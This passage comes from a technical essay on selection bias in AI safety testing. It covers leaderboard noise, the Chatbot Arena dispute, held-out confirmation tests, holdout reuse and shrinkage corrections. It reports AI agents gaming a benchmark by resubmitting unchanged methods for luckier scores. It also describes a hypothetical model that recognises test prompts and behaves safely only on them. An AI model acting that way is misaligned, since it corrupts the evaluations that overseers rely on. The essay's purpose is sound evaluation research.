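Test size matters at least as much. ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 images, so sampling noise moves the score of a classifier that gets 75% right by only about 0.2 percentage points. For a model that gets 60% right on a 16-item test, the noise is about 12 points. The results for ImageNet and for self-improvement loops are compatible because ImageNet scores contained very little noise for researchers to select on.

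Many language-model tests fall between these extremes. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, has 500 tasks, and noise moves a score near 79% by about 1.8 points. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the scores of the two entries tied for first among 173 were 0.9 points too high. That is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

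Xu and colleagues estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were overstated by 0.09 to 3.86 points. To measure the effect directly, they ranked the models on a random half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, 200 times per benchmark. The top score was wrong by an average of 2.38 points. Their correction, which estimates the bias by repeatedly redrawing tasks and reranking the models, reduced this error to 0.73 points. Scores on half a benchmark are noisier than scores on the whole, so the uncorrected error would be smaller for the published scores.

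These figures are points of accuracy, and errors of the same size would matter more in a safety test. An error of 0.9 points is small for a model that solves 79% of its tasks, but it would mean that a model with a measured failure rate of 1% really fails almost twice as often.

### How much similar candidates reduce the bias

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined how large a model's lead over a rival must be to count as evidence if the developer may have privately tested 27 versions and submitted the best. The required lead depends on how strongly the chance variation in the versions' scores is correlated. In the cases they considered, 27 similar versions required the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones.

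It is easy to use the wrong correlation when estimating how much selection matters. Yang and Chen trained five similar versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on two benchmarks. With all the questions pooled, the versions' answers had a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that selection would hardly matter. But leaderboards often give each benchmark equal weight. The smaller benchmark had 8.6% of the questions but contributed about 91% of the noise in the combined score, and the versions agreed much less on it. The correlation between the combined scores was only 0.46.

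A safety score that averages a large test and a small one could have the same weakness, because the small test would determine which candidate got lucky. Yang and Chen's correlation also depends on the kind of luck a developer worries about. It rose to 0.92 when they redrew whole subjects from the larger benchmark instead of single questions.

Hidden selection is often a secondary problem on leaderboards. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between neighbouring models and found that 391 would be too small to be statistically convincing even if the developer had tested only one version.

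### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how companies used it before launching their models. They collected 5,864 Arena comparisons from January to March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. They found 27 private versions that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. Providers did not have to publish every version's score, so a company could pick the version that people liked best.

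The Arena team objected to the claim that this could raise a score by 100 points or more. Both sides used a statistical model called Bradley–Terry, which gives each language model a strength β and sets the chance that model i beats model j at 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)). The Arena then rescales the strengths into scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 52%. According to the team's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Singh and colleagues' original simulation left out the rescaling and drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread.

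| Calculation | Versions tested | What makes their scores differ | Gain for the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, original | 20 | A spread chosen for the simulation | About 100 points |
| Singh and colleagues, revised | 20 | Real differences in quality, plus noise from simulated votes | About 50 points |
| Arena team | 50 | Only noise, from 3,000 votes each | About 11 points |

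The 11-point figure comes from LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. A rough check supports it. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the highest score among 50 identical models would be about 14 points too high. Ties make the votes less noisy, which lowers this estimate.

The revised figure of 50 points may be a fair estimate of the advantage a company gets from private testing, but the Arena team's figure is the better guide to how much luck inflates the winner's score. For the best of 20 versions to score 50 points above the average, their scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each version had 3,000 votes, noise would explain only about 5% of that variation. By the reliability rule, luck would account for about three of the 50 points, and the rest would be a real improvement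 from choosing a better model.

Singh and colleagues also ran a real test in which they submitted the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals, about 20 points either side, overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but ordinary noise is enough to cause the winner's curse. If two identical models were scored with intervals that wide, the higher score would be about six points too high on average.

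LMArena's more important argument is that the bias fades as new votes come in after release. How fast it fades depends on whether the old votes still count. If the Arena pools all votes, a bias of 11 points from the first 3,000 votes would fall to about seven points after 2,000 new votes and just under three after 9,000. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The bias in a safety score from a fixed set of prompts would not fade unless the developer ran new prompts.

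In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A company comparing a new version with an old one should therefore not rely on their Arena scores alone. But correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the finding gives little reason to think that the bias is far larger than LMArena calculated.

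### Methods chosen on safety benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026), describes an experiment that comes closer to safety testing. Working through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the three had AI agents search for ways to train safer models. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one problem at a time, such as deception or obeying harmful requests. The agents proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, saw the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

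The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each of ten problems. For each method, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed. The best method closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards.

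They therefore checked the winners on tests that the agents had not been optimising:

- A held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw. The method with the best score on the original benchmarks beat the untrained model here on all ten problems.
- Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The chosen method did better than the untrained model on almost every problem and length of conversation.
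- Larger models, with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters. The gains on the held-out benchmark carried over to these as well.

To decide which methods to test on Petri and the larger models, Chen and colleagues picked the leading method with the best held-out score. This made the held-out score a selected score too, so they treated Petri as the final test because they had not used it to choose anything.

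This is good evidence that the methods made the small models safer, but it doesn't show how far the original scores overstated the improvement. The benchmarks, the held-out test and Petri measure different behaviour on different scales, so the difference between two scores doesn't measure the effect of luck. A method could also beat the untrained model on every test and still have an inflated score on the first.

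Some agents tried to exploit the winner's curse. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, only one of which had reached the top three on its leaderboard. A developer that lets AI agents do its safety training would need to record repeated submissions, since they would not appear in a log of the best scores.

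In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check. Because the 65% is the best result of many attempts, the solution may be more than seven points behind the released model.

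### Public and hidden safety prompts

Keeping safety prompts secret helps against training on the test. Singh and colleagues showed how much such training can raise scores by training a model on data from Chatbot Arena. As the Arena's share of the training data rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and so doesn't show what would happen with human voters. But many safety tests also use AI judges, so the result may be more relevant to them than to the Arena.

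Chen and colleagues found something similar with safety. When their agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Hiding the benchmark's test questions from the agents was not enough to prevent this.

Keeping a benchmark private does not remove selection bias either because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the bias comes from sampling noise. If a developer tests 20 checkpoints on secret prompts and releases the one that scores best, its score is as biased as it would be on public prompts.

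A gap between public and hidden scores is therefore hard to interpret, because the hidden prompts may be harder, the model may have learned the public ones, or the developer may have chosen a checkpoint that scored well on the public set by luck. To isolate the effect of luck, a developer could split its hidden prompts at random, use one half to choose the model, and then test the chosen model on the other half. The average drop in score from the first half to the second, over many such choices, would measure that effect. Any remaining gap between the second half and the public prompts would have other causes.

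None of these studies isolates selection bias in a real release gate. Hu and Tang had the rejected versions' scores but did not test safety, and Singh and colleagues studied real releases but could not see the private scores. Chen and colleagues could probably come closest with their data by rescoring each winning model on new questions from the same safety benchmarks and reporting how far the scores fell.

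## Confirming safety with tests kept out of selection

A developer that rescored its chosen model on new questions would learn how lucky the first score was. It would also have a second score without that luck, as long as the new questions played no part in choosing the model. This is a held-out test, and the developer should run it in five steps:

1. Freeze the candidate, including its weights, system prompt and safeguards. A change to any of them makes a new candidate.
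2. Fix the measure and the pass rule. This means deciding what counts as a failure, who or what grades the answers, and how many failures are acceptable.
3. Draw fresh items at random from the kind of input the claim is about.
4. Run the test once.
5. Report the result, whatever it is.

The second step has to cover small details, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the safety verdict on a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict on 20 answers to the same prompt only 92.5% of the time. If the developer hasn't fixed the random seeds and the number of answers per prompt, it can rerun a disappointing test with new settings and call the second run the real one.

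If the developer always reports the result, the estimate is unbiased, because luck on the test did not affect which candidate took it or whether anyone saw the score.

Some bias returns if people see only the passes. Suppose a candidate has a true failure rate of 1% and is allowed at most three failures on 300 fresh prompts. It passes 65% of the time, with an average measured failure rate of 0.66%, and fails 35% of the time, with an average of 1.63%. The average across all results is exactly 1%, but released models have normally passed this test, so people who read only about released models see the 0.66% average. A developer can reduce this bias by using more prompts, or avoid it by running a final test with no pass rule and always publishing the score.

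### How many prompts a safety claim needs

The simplest pass rule allows no failures. Under this rule, a candidate with true failure rate p passes a test of n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.049, so a candidate with no failures in 300 prompts has a 95% upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate. The usual shortcut estimates this bound by dividing three by the number of prompts, so a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this old result from medical statistics to AI safety tests.

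A zero-failure rule needs the fewest prompts, but it rejects many good candidates. The table shows how many prompts a developer needs if it allows a few failures, and how often a candidate with a true failure rate of 0.5% would then pass the test for the 1% bound.

| Failures allowed | Prompts for a 1% bound | Prompts for a 0.1% bound | Chance that a 0.5% candidate passes the 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
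| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 | 46% |

These figures come from the exact binomial method of Clopper and Pearson, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to harmful outputs. When a test finds no harmful outputs, the method's lower bound is zero, so the result is compatible with both a perfectly safe model and one that fails almost 1% of the time.

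The 95% measures how well the test catches bad candidates, not the chance that a passing candidate is good. In the pool used for the earlier calculations, where true failure rates averaged 2%, about 9% of candidates with no failures in 300 prompts would still have a true failure rate above 1%. The share would be higher in a worse pool.

The prompts also have to be independent. If a developer writes 100 prompts and rewords each one three ways, and the model always treats the three rewordings alike, the test has only 100 independent items. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%.

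Testing for very rare failures takes an impractical number of prompts. Kaur considers how much a test with no failures should shift someone's belief between two possibilities, an unsafe model and one that fails half as often. If the unsafe model fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000, passing 100,000 prompts without a failure can't double the odds in favour of the safer model. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

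One alternative is a more searching test. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One unsuccessful campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts when the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts. But if the campaign succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, an unsuccessful attempt would be no evidence of safety. Interpreting the result therefore requires knowing the campaign's success rate against both kinds of model, and Kaur's rates are illustrative rather than measured.

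### How repeated tries defeat the bound

The calculation for the 1% bound assumes one candidate and one test. Suppose a developer has ten candidates that each fail on 1% of prompts, and tests each on 300 fresh prompts. Each has a 4.9% chance of passing with no failures, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.951^10, or about 40%. With 50 candidates it is 92%. If the developer releases the first to pass and reports "no failures in 300 prompts", the report is true, but it no longer supports the 1% bound with 95% confidence.

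Fresh prompts don't solve this problem, because each new set gives the developer another chance to pass by luck. The solution is to divide the 5% allowance for error among the planned attempts. With ten attempts, each gets 0.5%, and a zero-failure test then requires 528 prompts instead of 299, which is less than twice as many. The stricter test also rejects more good candidates. A candidate with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass the 299-prompt test 74% of the time and the 528-prompt test 59% of the time.

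A developer that doesn't know in advance how many attempts it will make can halve the allowance each time. The first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. For a 1% bound with no failures, the first attempt needs 368 prompts and each later one needs about 69 more, which makes 988 for the tenth. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) analyses this schedule for companies that must have an AI system certified repeatedly. If the allowance were reset in full each time, the chance of at least one false certification would approach 100% as borderline systems kept returning. The paper also shows that a regulator could set one allowance for a whole company and let the company divide it among its products without weakening the guarantee.

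A failed attempt has to use up its share of the allowance too. Otherwise, a developer could keep trying until a bad candidate passed by chance. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) therefore counts the allowance by attempt. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), which deals with systems trained in simulation, makes an exception for candidates that pass, whose share carries over to later tests. This is legitimate because, if the pass was correct, the test made no error, and if it was wrong, the false approval that the allowance was meant to prevent has already happened.

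### What to do after a failed confirmation

When a candidate fails, the developer's staff will read the harmful answers to find out why, change the training and produce a new candidate. This is sensible, but the test is no longer held out, because its results have shaped the new candidate. A pass on the same prompts may only show that the developer fixed the answers to those prompts.

The cleanest response is to move the used prompts into the development set, draw new ones, and set a smaller error allowance for the next attempt. But good prompts can be expensive, especially if experts must write them or each one is a long task. Several methods therefore let a developer reuse a hidden test by limiting what the developer learns from the results.

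Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* why this can work. If a developer has received only k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers, and each leads to one next candidate. The hidden items can affect the candidate only through these answers, so the test only needs to be strict enough to cover all the possible candidates at once.

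If a release process stops at the first pass and the developer learns only that an attempt failed, the same 528 hidden prompts could serve for all ten attempts. A developer reaches the tenth attempt only by failing nine times in a row, so each attempt has only one possible history. If the developer also learned the number of failures each time, there would be hundreds of possible answers per attempt, and 528 prompts would no longer be enough for the guarantee. Because the results reveal so little, the hidden test can't help anyone fix the model, and the developer needs separate prompts for that.

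Dwork and colleagues also designed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, which allows more detailed answers. An analyst proposes a measurement, and the program compares its values on the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that. If they differ, the analyst gets a figure with random noise added. The program can answer a very large number of questions as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often, because only the answers that expose overfitting use up much of the holdout.

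Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, developed a similar method for machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit many entries and see their scores on a leaderboard. The Ladder releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so a team can't build on small lucky changes. When Blum and Hardt attacked a standard leaderboard and the Ladder, the standard leaderboard's accuracy fell rapidly with the number of entries, while the Ladder had only a small bias. On entries from a real competition, the two leaderboards were nearly the same, because the teams had done little overfitting.

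The Ladder's guarantee is too loose for most safety gates. The error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of prompts. For ten submissions and 3,000 prompts, the bound is about 15 percentage points if the formula's unstated constant is one. That may be tolerable for ranking classifiers, but not for distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, combine limited feedback with an error allowance in a method called REUSE. It is meant for AI agents that keep modifying themselves, so it can't stop at the first success and has to cover many more histories. In round t, after p earlier promotions and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets this allowance:

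allowance = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

Here α is the total allowance, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions among the earlier rounds. With α = 5% and eight candidates per round, the allowance in round 50 after three promotions is about one in 77 trillion. A candidate could still meet it by succeeding on just under 50 tasks that the current version fails, without failing any that the current version gets right.

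Sun and colleagues tested REUSE while a language model spent 200 rounds improving a program that classifies forest cover. With other evaluation methods, up to 20.7% of promotions were false, meaning that the new version was no better on held-out data. REUSE produced no false promotions, and the final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. But REUSE tests whether each version is better than the last, so showing that a failure rate is below a fixed limit would require a different test.

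These corrections assume the worst case, in which every attempt is a separate chance to pass by luck. Successive versions of a model are usually similar, so the corrections are stricter than they need to be. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), several of whom work at the FDA, account for this similarity in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. Their method can approve substantially more good modifications than earlier methods while still controlling the error rate.

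### Tests held by outsiders

Limited feedback works only if the developer doesn't see the rest of the test, which is easier to ensure when someone else holds the prompts. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) draws on experience of running machine-learning competitions, where organisers keep a final test set private. Competitors can overfit even to hidden questions if they learn whether their scores improved. Gal also argues that the person who designs a safety measure should not be the one who attacks the model, because a designer wants to close loopholes in the measure and an attacker wants to use them.

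A developer can still try repeatedly to pass a test held by an outsider, so the outsider has to count every submission, including versions the developer later abandons or renames.

Developers may also learn what kinds of questions to expect. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between a developer and an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve on anything else. If the evaluator instead picks tasks at random and in secret, the developer does best by preparing broadly. But each round reveals some tasks, so the developer gradually learns where to specialise.

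Using more tasks per round makes scores less noisy but reveals more of the possible tasks. In the model, if there are 1,000 possible tasks and each round reveals 50, the upper limit on the harm from specialising reaches half its maximum after 20 rounds. The evaluator can counter this only by adding new kinds of tasks, because fresh examples of the same kinds follow the same pattern. Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a partly simulated experiment on a capability benchmark, so how fast real developers learn a private safety test remains unknown.

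### Three methods from 2026

Other researchers have tried to get more out of limited test data than a single held-out test does. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, which splits the data repeatedly. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) proposes a gate for accepting updates to a model. Chen and Li's method, Hybrid Certified, also judges updates.

| Method | What it estimates or decides | How it deals with selection | Main limit for a safety gate |
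|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | The average performance of a rule for choosing from a shortlist | Chooses on one half of the data and scores on the other, many times | Describes the rule, not the released model |
| BRIDGE | Whether an update beats the current model | Chooses on two thirds of the data and judges on the rest, in rotation | Tested only on models for tabular data |
| Hybrid Certified | Whether an update beats a model chosen for its high score | Lets the chosen model's luck count against the update | Leaves the chosen model's own score inflated |

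SIREN starts after a developer has finished searching and frozen a shortlist of candidates. It splits a separate pool of test items in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to weight the candidates, giving higher scorers more weight, and the other half to measure performance. It then averages the results and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for the selection.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 open models. The best candidate's score on the data used to select it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points. But the reference value was the performance of SIREN's own weighting rule. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average errors were 0.22 points for the best candidate's score and 0.24 for SIREN.

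Most of the apparent bias therefore came from the two methods measuring different things. SIREN weights candidates nearly equally in these experiments. A candidate that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%, so the result is close to the shortlist's average. That figure is right for a developer that picks from its shortlist almost at random, but a developer that releases its best candidate needs a held-out test of that candidate.

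BRIDGE uses data the developer already has to decide whether to replace a current model. It splits the data into three parts, chooses the best update on two of them and tests it on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It then resamples the pooled results 20,000 times and accepts the update only if at least 95% of the resamples show an improvement of more than half a percentage point.

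On 11 datasets not used to develop BRIDGE, Sunaryono compared it with simply accepting any update that looked better. Of the updates accepted under the simple rule, 19.1% turned out to be no better on data held out from the start, compared with 1.1% under BRIDGE. Small apparent improvements were the least reliable. The simple rule accepted all 459 updates that seemed to help by at most one point, 164 of them wrongly, while BRIDGE accepted none.

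A plain held-out test did almost as well as BRIDGE at keeping out bad updates. When Sunaryono reserved a third of the data for confirmation, 1.3% of accepted updates were not improvements. BRIDGE accepted more updates, 26 per 100 decisions compared with 14 for the held-out test, because it used all the data for judging. It still missed more than half of the worthwhile updates that the simple rule accepted. A developer might accept those misses in a safety gate, but not where it needs to fix problems quickly. BRIDGE also chooses its final update again on all the data, so the model it deploys can differ from those it judged.

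### When a lucky parent makes an update harder to approve

Developers often pick the best of several checkpoints on a set of prompts, train it further, and want to know whether the updated model (the child) is better than the chosen checkpoint (the parent). In Hybrid Certified, Chen and Li show that developers can often keep the parent's old score for this comparison. The usual advice is to discard that score, because it is probably too good, and test both models on new prompts.

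The measured improvement is the child's score minus the parent's, so a lucky parent score makes the child look worse. Suppose the parent has a true failure rate of 2% but showed 1% on the prompts that selected it, and the child truly fails 1.5% of the time. If the child's measured rate on those prompts matches its true rate, it will look half a percentage point worse than the parent when it is actually half a point better. The developer may therefore reject a good update, but the parent's luck won't help a bad one pass.

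In practice the child shares some of the parent's luck, because it answers many prompts the same way. In Chen and Li's experiments, which measured accuracy, the parents' scores were 1.3 to 3.3 points too high on average, and improvements looked 1.1 to 1.8 points smaller than they were.

A bias in the safe direction on average doesn't guarantee safety, because individual results could still be wrong. Hybrid Certified therefore uses an exact test. The test counts only the prompts where one model succeeds and the other fails, and computes the probability that the child would win at least that many if each were decided by a coin toss. If the models differ on ten prompts, the child must win at least nine. Chen and Li prove that when the child is no better than its parent, the test approves it at most 5% of the time, even if the candidate parents tend to fail on the same prompts. The proof works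 because the child can win a prompt only if the parent failed it, and each failure made the parent less likely to be chosen.

The guarantee holds only if the prompts are independent draws, the developer chose the parent by its top score, and the developer fixed the recipe for the update without looking at the selection prompts. The last condition may be the hardest to meet in safety work, because developers often train specifically on the failures they found in testing.

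The main benefit is that each comparison needs only one new run, because the developer already has the parent's answers. This means 256 new runs give 256 comparisons instead of 128. In two planned experiments, Hybrid Certified led to about the same final accuracy as a test on fresh prompts. It could also stop early when the remaining prompts could no longer change the decision, and it skipped nearly twice as many runs as the fresh test. In older data where updates helped only modestly, it approved 99 of 112 good updates, compared with 86 for the fresh test.

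None of this corrects the parent's own safety estimate, because the luck that makes the update look worse by comparison also makes the parent look safer than it is. In the example, the developer that rejects the child keeps a model with a true failure rate of 2% and a recorded rate of 1%. It has avoided a bad update but still needs a held-out test to estimate how safe the parent is. The 5% chance of approving an update that is no better than its parent also applies to only one update. Over ten such updates in a row, the chance of approving at least one could again reach about 40%.

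### What a held-out test cannot repair

All of these methods deal with luck and selection, but a held-out test still measures the wrong thing if its items don't represent real use. If a model has no failures on 3,000 English prompts, a developer can claim a failure rate below 0.1% for similar prompts, but not for other languages or for tasks that last for hours.

Adding fresh prompts does not correct a grader's errors either. If an automatic grader misses half of all harmful answers, a model with a true failure rate of 1% passes the 300-prompt test 22% of the time instead of 5%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the grader's error on a second fresh sample and subtracting an upper limit on that error from the result. If the error is large or uncertain, the outcome is inconclusive however good the score is. For rare failures,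 the second sample would have to include enough harmful answers to show how many the grader misses, so a developer may need to collect or create some.

A model that recognises tests is harder to deal with. Suppose it fails on 1% of prompts in ordinary use, but recognises 80% of test prompts as tests and never fails on those. Its failure rate in the test is then 0.2%, and it has a 55% chance of passing 300 prompts without a failure. Volkswagen's cars similarly switched to a low-pollution mode during laboratory tests, but on the road they emitted about 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed. Repeating the laboratory test on more cars would have produced the same low figure. Gal uses the case to show that evaluators should expect companies to exploit loopholes in a test.

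## Correcting a passing score with shrinkage and related estimators

A held-out test requires new prompts and access to the model. Someone who has neither can still correct a passing score with shrinkage, which moves the score towards what is typical of similar candidates. It moves the score further when the test was short.

The calculation starts with a prior, which states which failure rates were plausible before the test. A Beta(a, b) prior makes a failure rate p plausible in proportion to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). If the candidate then fails x of n independent prompts, the probability of that result is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x). Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

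p^(a + x − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − x − 1)

This is another beta distribution, called the posterior, with a + x in place of a and b + n − x in place of b. A Beta(a, b) distribution has an average of a / (a + b), so the corrected estimate is:

estimated failure rate = (a + x) / (a + b + n)

With the Beta(2, 98) prior from the earlier calculations, a candidate with no failures in 300 prompts has an estimated failure rate of 2 / 400, or 0.5%. This is a weighted average, with 75% of the weight on the candidate's own score of zero and 25% on the pool's average of 2%. Under the posterior, there is a 95% chance that the true failure rate is below about 1.2%.

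The formula does not use the pass mark, but the estimates for all the passing candidates still average 0.92%, the same as their average true failure rate.

A score can need correcting even when the test is unbiased. Senn (2008) explains that unbiased measurements of the same true value average out to that value, but it doesn't follow that the true values behind a given measurement average out to that measurement. Senn compares assuming that it does to concluding that all Europeans are Greek because all Greeks are European.

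### Learning the prior from earlier candidates

A developer rarely knows a and b but can estimate them from the scores of earlier candidates, a method called empirical Bayes. Suppose each earlier candidate answered 300 prompts and their scores averaged 2%. Subtracting sampling noise from the variance of the scores, as in the reliability calculation, leaves 1.94 squared percentage points for real differences between candidates, or 0.000194 in decimal form. For a beta distribution with average μ and variance v, a + b equals μ(1 − μ) / v − 1. Here that is 0.0196 / 0.000194 − 1, or about 100, so a is about 2 and b is about 98.

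Sometimes the scores vary less than noise alone would predict, which makes the estimated real variance negative. For normally distributed data, the usual remedy is to limit the shrinkage so that no estimate moves past the group average (Bowden, Brannath and Glimm, 2014, *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean*).

Tweedie's formula, which Bradley Efron applied to selection bias in 2011, does without an explicit prior. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation e, it is:

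corrected score = measured score + e² × slope of ln f at the measured score

Here f is the density of measured scores among all candidates. If slightly worse scores are more common than slightly better ones, the slope is positive and the formula raises the estimated failure rate. It does so because a candidate with an unusually good score is more likely to be a slightly worse candidate that got lucky than a slightly better one that got unlucky. When f is a normal curve, the formula gives the same result as the reliability rule.

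A related formula works for counts of rare failures:

expected failures on a retest = (x + 1) × (candidates with x + 1 failures) / (candidates with x failures)

In the earlier example, 6.1% of candidates had no failures in 300 prompts and 9.2% had one. A candidate with no failures should therefore average 9.2 / 6.1, or about 1.5, failures on a retest. That is a failure rate of 0.5%, the same answer as before, but calculated without using a or b.

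Developers should also keep records of rejected candidates, because the formula corrects a score of three failures using the number of candidates that had four, and those candidates failed the gate. The formula also requires many candidates. With only 20, a developer would expect about one with no failures and two with one failure, so one candidate more or fewer could change the result greatly.

### How drug developers discount phase II results

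Drug developers often use a phase II result to decide how many patients a phase III trial needs. If that result overestimates the drug's effect, the phase III trial will be too small. Erdmann, Kirchner and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs*, compared two ways of reducing the phase II estimate. One multiplies it by a fixed factor. Earlier researchers had suggested about 0.9 if the drug is expected to work equally well in both phases. The other subtracts a fixed number of standard errors, and earlier researchers had suggested one or two.

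Erdmann and colleagues calculated the most profitable plan for a cancer drug under 21 combinations of possible rewards and prior beliefs. Discounting the estimate raised the expected profit in all of them, and multiplying it by a factor did better than subtracting from it. In the least favourable case, the expected profit rose from $7.6 million to about $10 million. The best factor ranged from 0.65 to 0.80, and the best subtraction from about 0.1 to 0.8 standard errors. In these examples, the suggested factor discounted the estimate too little and the suggested subtraction discounted it too much.

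The best discounts also weren't always the most accurate. Some overcorrected, because a larger phase III trial was more likely to succeed and was worth the extra cost. An AI developer that wants an accurate failure rate therefore can't use these numbers unchanged.

A fixed factor also can't correct a failure rate of zero, because zero times any factor is still zero. A developer could instead keep a fixed share of the candidate's improvement over the pool average. This is the reliability rule with a guessed reliability instead of a measured one.

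In *Selection bias, investment decisions and treatment effect distributions*, Wiklund and Burman examined how much the prior matters. They simulated three pools of drugs whose effects averaged 1 in each pool but had differently shaped distributions. A drug went on to phase III if its phase II result was statistically significant. The table shows averages for the drugs that went on to phase III.

| Pool of drugs | Estimate, 20 patients per group | True effect, 20 patients per group | Estimate, 200 patients per group | True effect, 200 patients per group |
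|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half have no effect, the rest centre on 2 | 2.79 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| Small effects are the most common (exponential) | 2.82 | 2.10 | 1.56 | 1.51 |
| Nearly all have some effect (lognormal) | 2.52 | 1.42 | 1.22 | 1.14 |

With 20 patients per group, the overstatement is about 0.7 in the first two pools and 1.1 in the third. With 200, it is less than 0.1 in all three.

Wiklund and Burman found that the Bayesian estimate is unbiased when the prior matches the true pool. They then analysed drugs from the lognormal pool as if half of all drugs had no effect. This wrong prior still removed much of the bias in small trials, but in larger ones it made the bias worse by overcorrecting high estimates and raising some low estimates that were already too high. The wrong prior had the correct average effect, so the error came entirely from its shape.

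The exponential prior did better in the same test. Its correction is to subtract a multiple of the sampling variance from the estimate. In these simulations, it subtracts about 0.9 with 20 patients per group and 0.09 with 200. It lowers the lognormal pool's average estimate from 2.52 to about 1.6, much closer to the true value of 1.42.

Wiklund and Burman collected results from 1,077 phase II trials in a public registry to see which shape was realistic. The lognormal and exponential shapes fitted reasonably well, and better than the mixture with many useless drugs. But many trials had not reported their results, and the data did not show whether an effect was helpful or harmful, so even a large public record may give a distorted prior.

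Their Covid-19 example is closer to a safety gate because it uses a death rate. Suppose 20% of patients die on standard care, and researchers compare 50 patients on each new drug with 50 on standard care. If a drug with a true death rate of 15% passes, its trial will on average show a rate of only 10%.

### Estimates that use the pass rule but no prior

Other methods need only the candidate's own results and the pass rule, and are designed to be right on average among candidates that passed. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2023) calls this conditional unbiasedness, as opposed to being right on average across all possible trial outcomes. The average among passing candidates is the relevant one for a model that reaches the public only if it passes.

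A simple conditional estimate is the failure rate at which a model's average score, counting only the attempts that pass, would equal the observed score. The table applies this estimate to the gate that allows up to three failures in 300 prompts.

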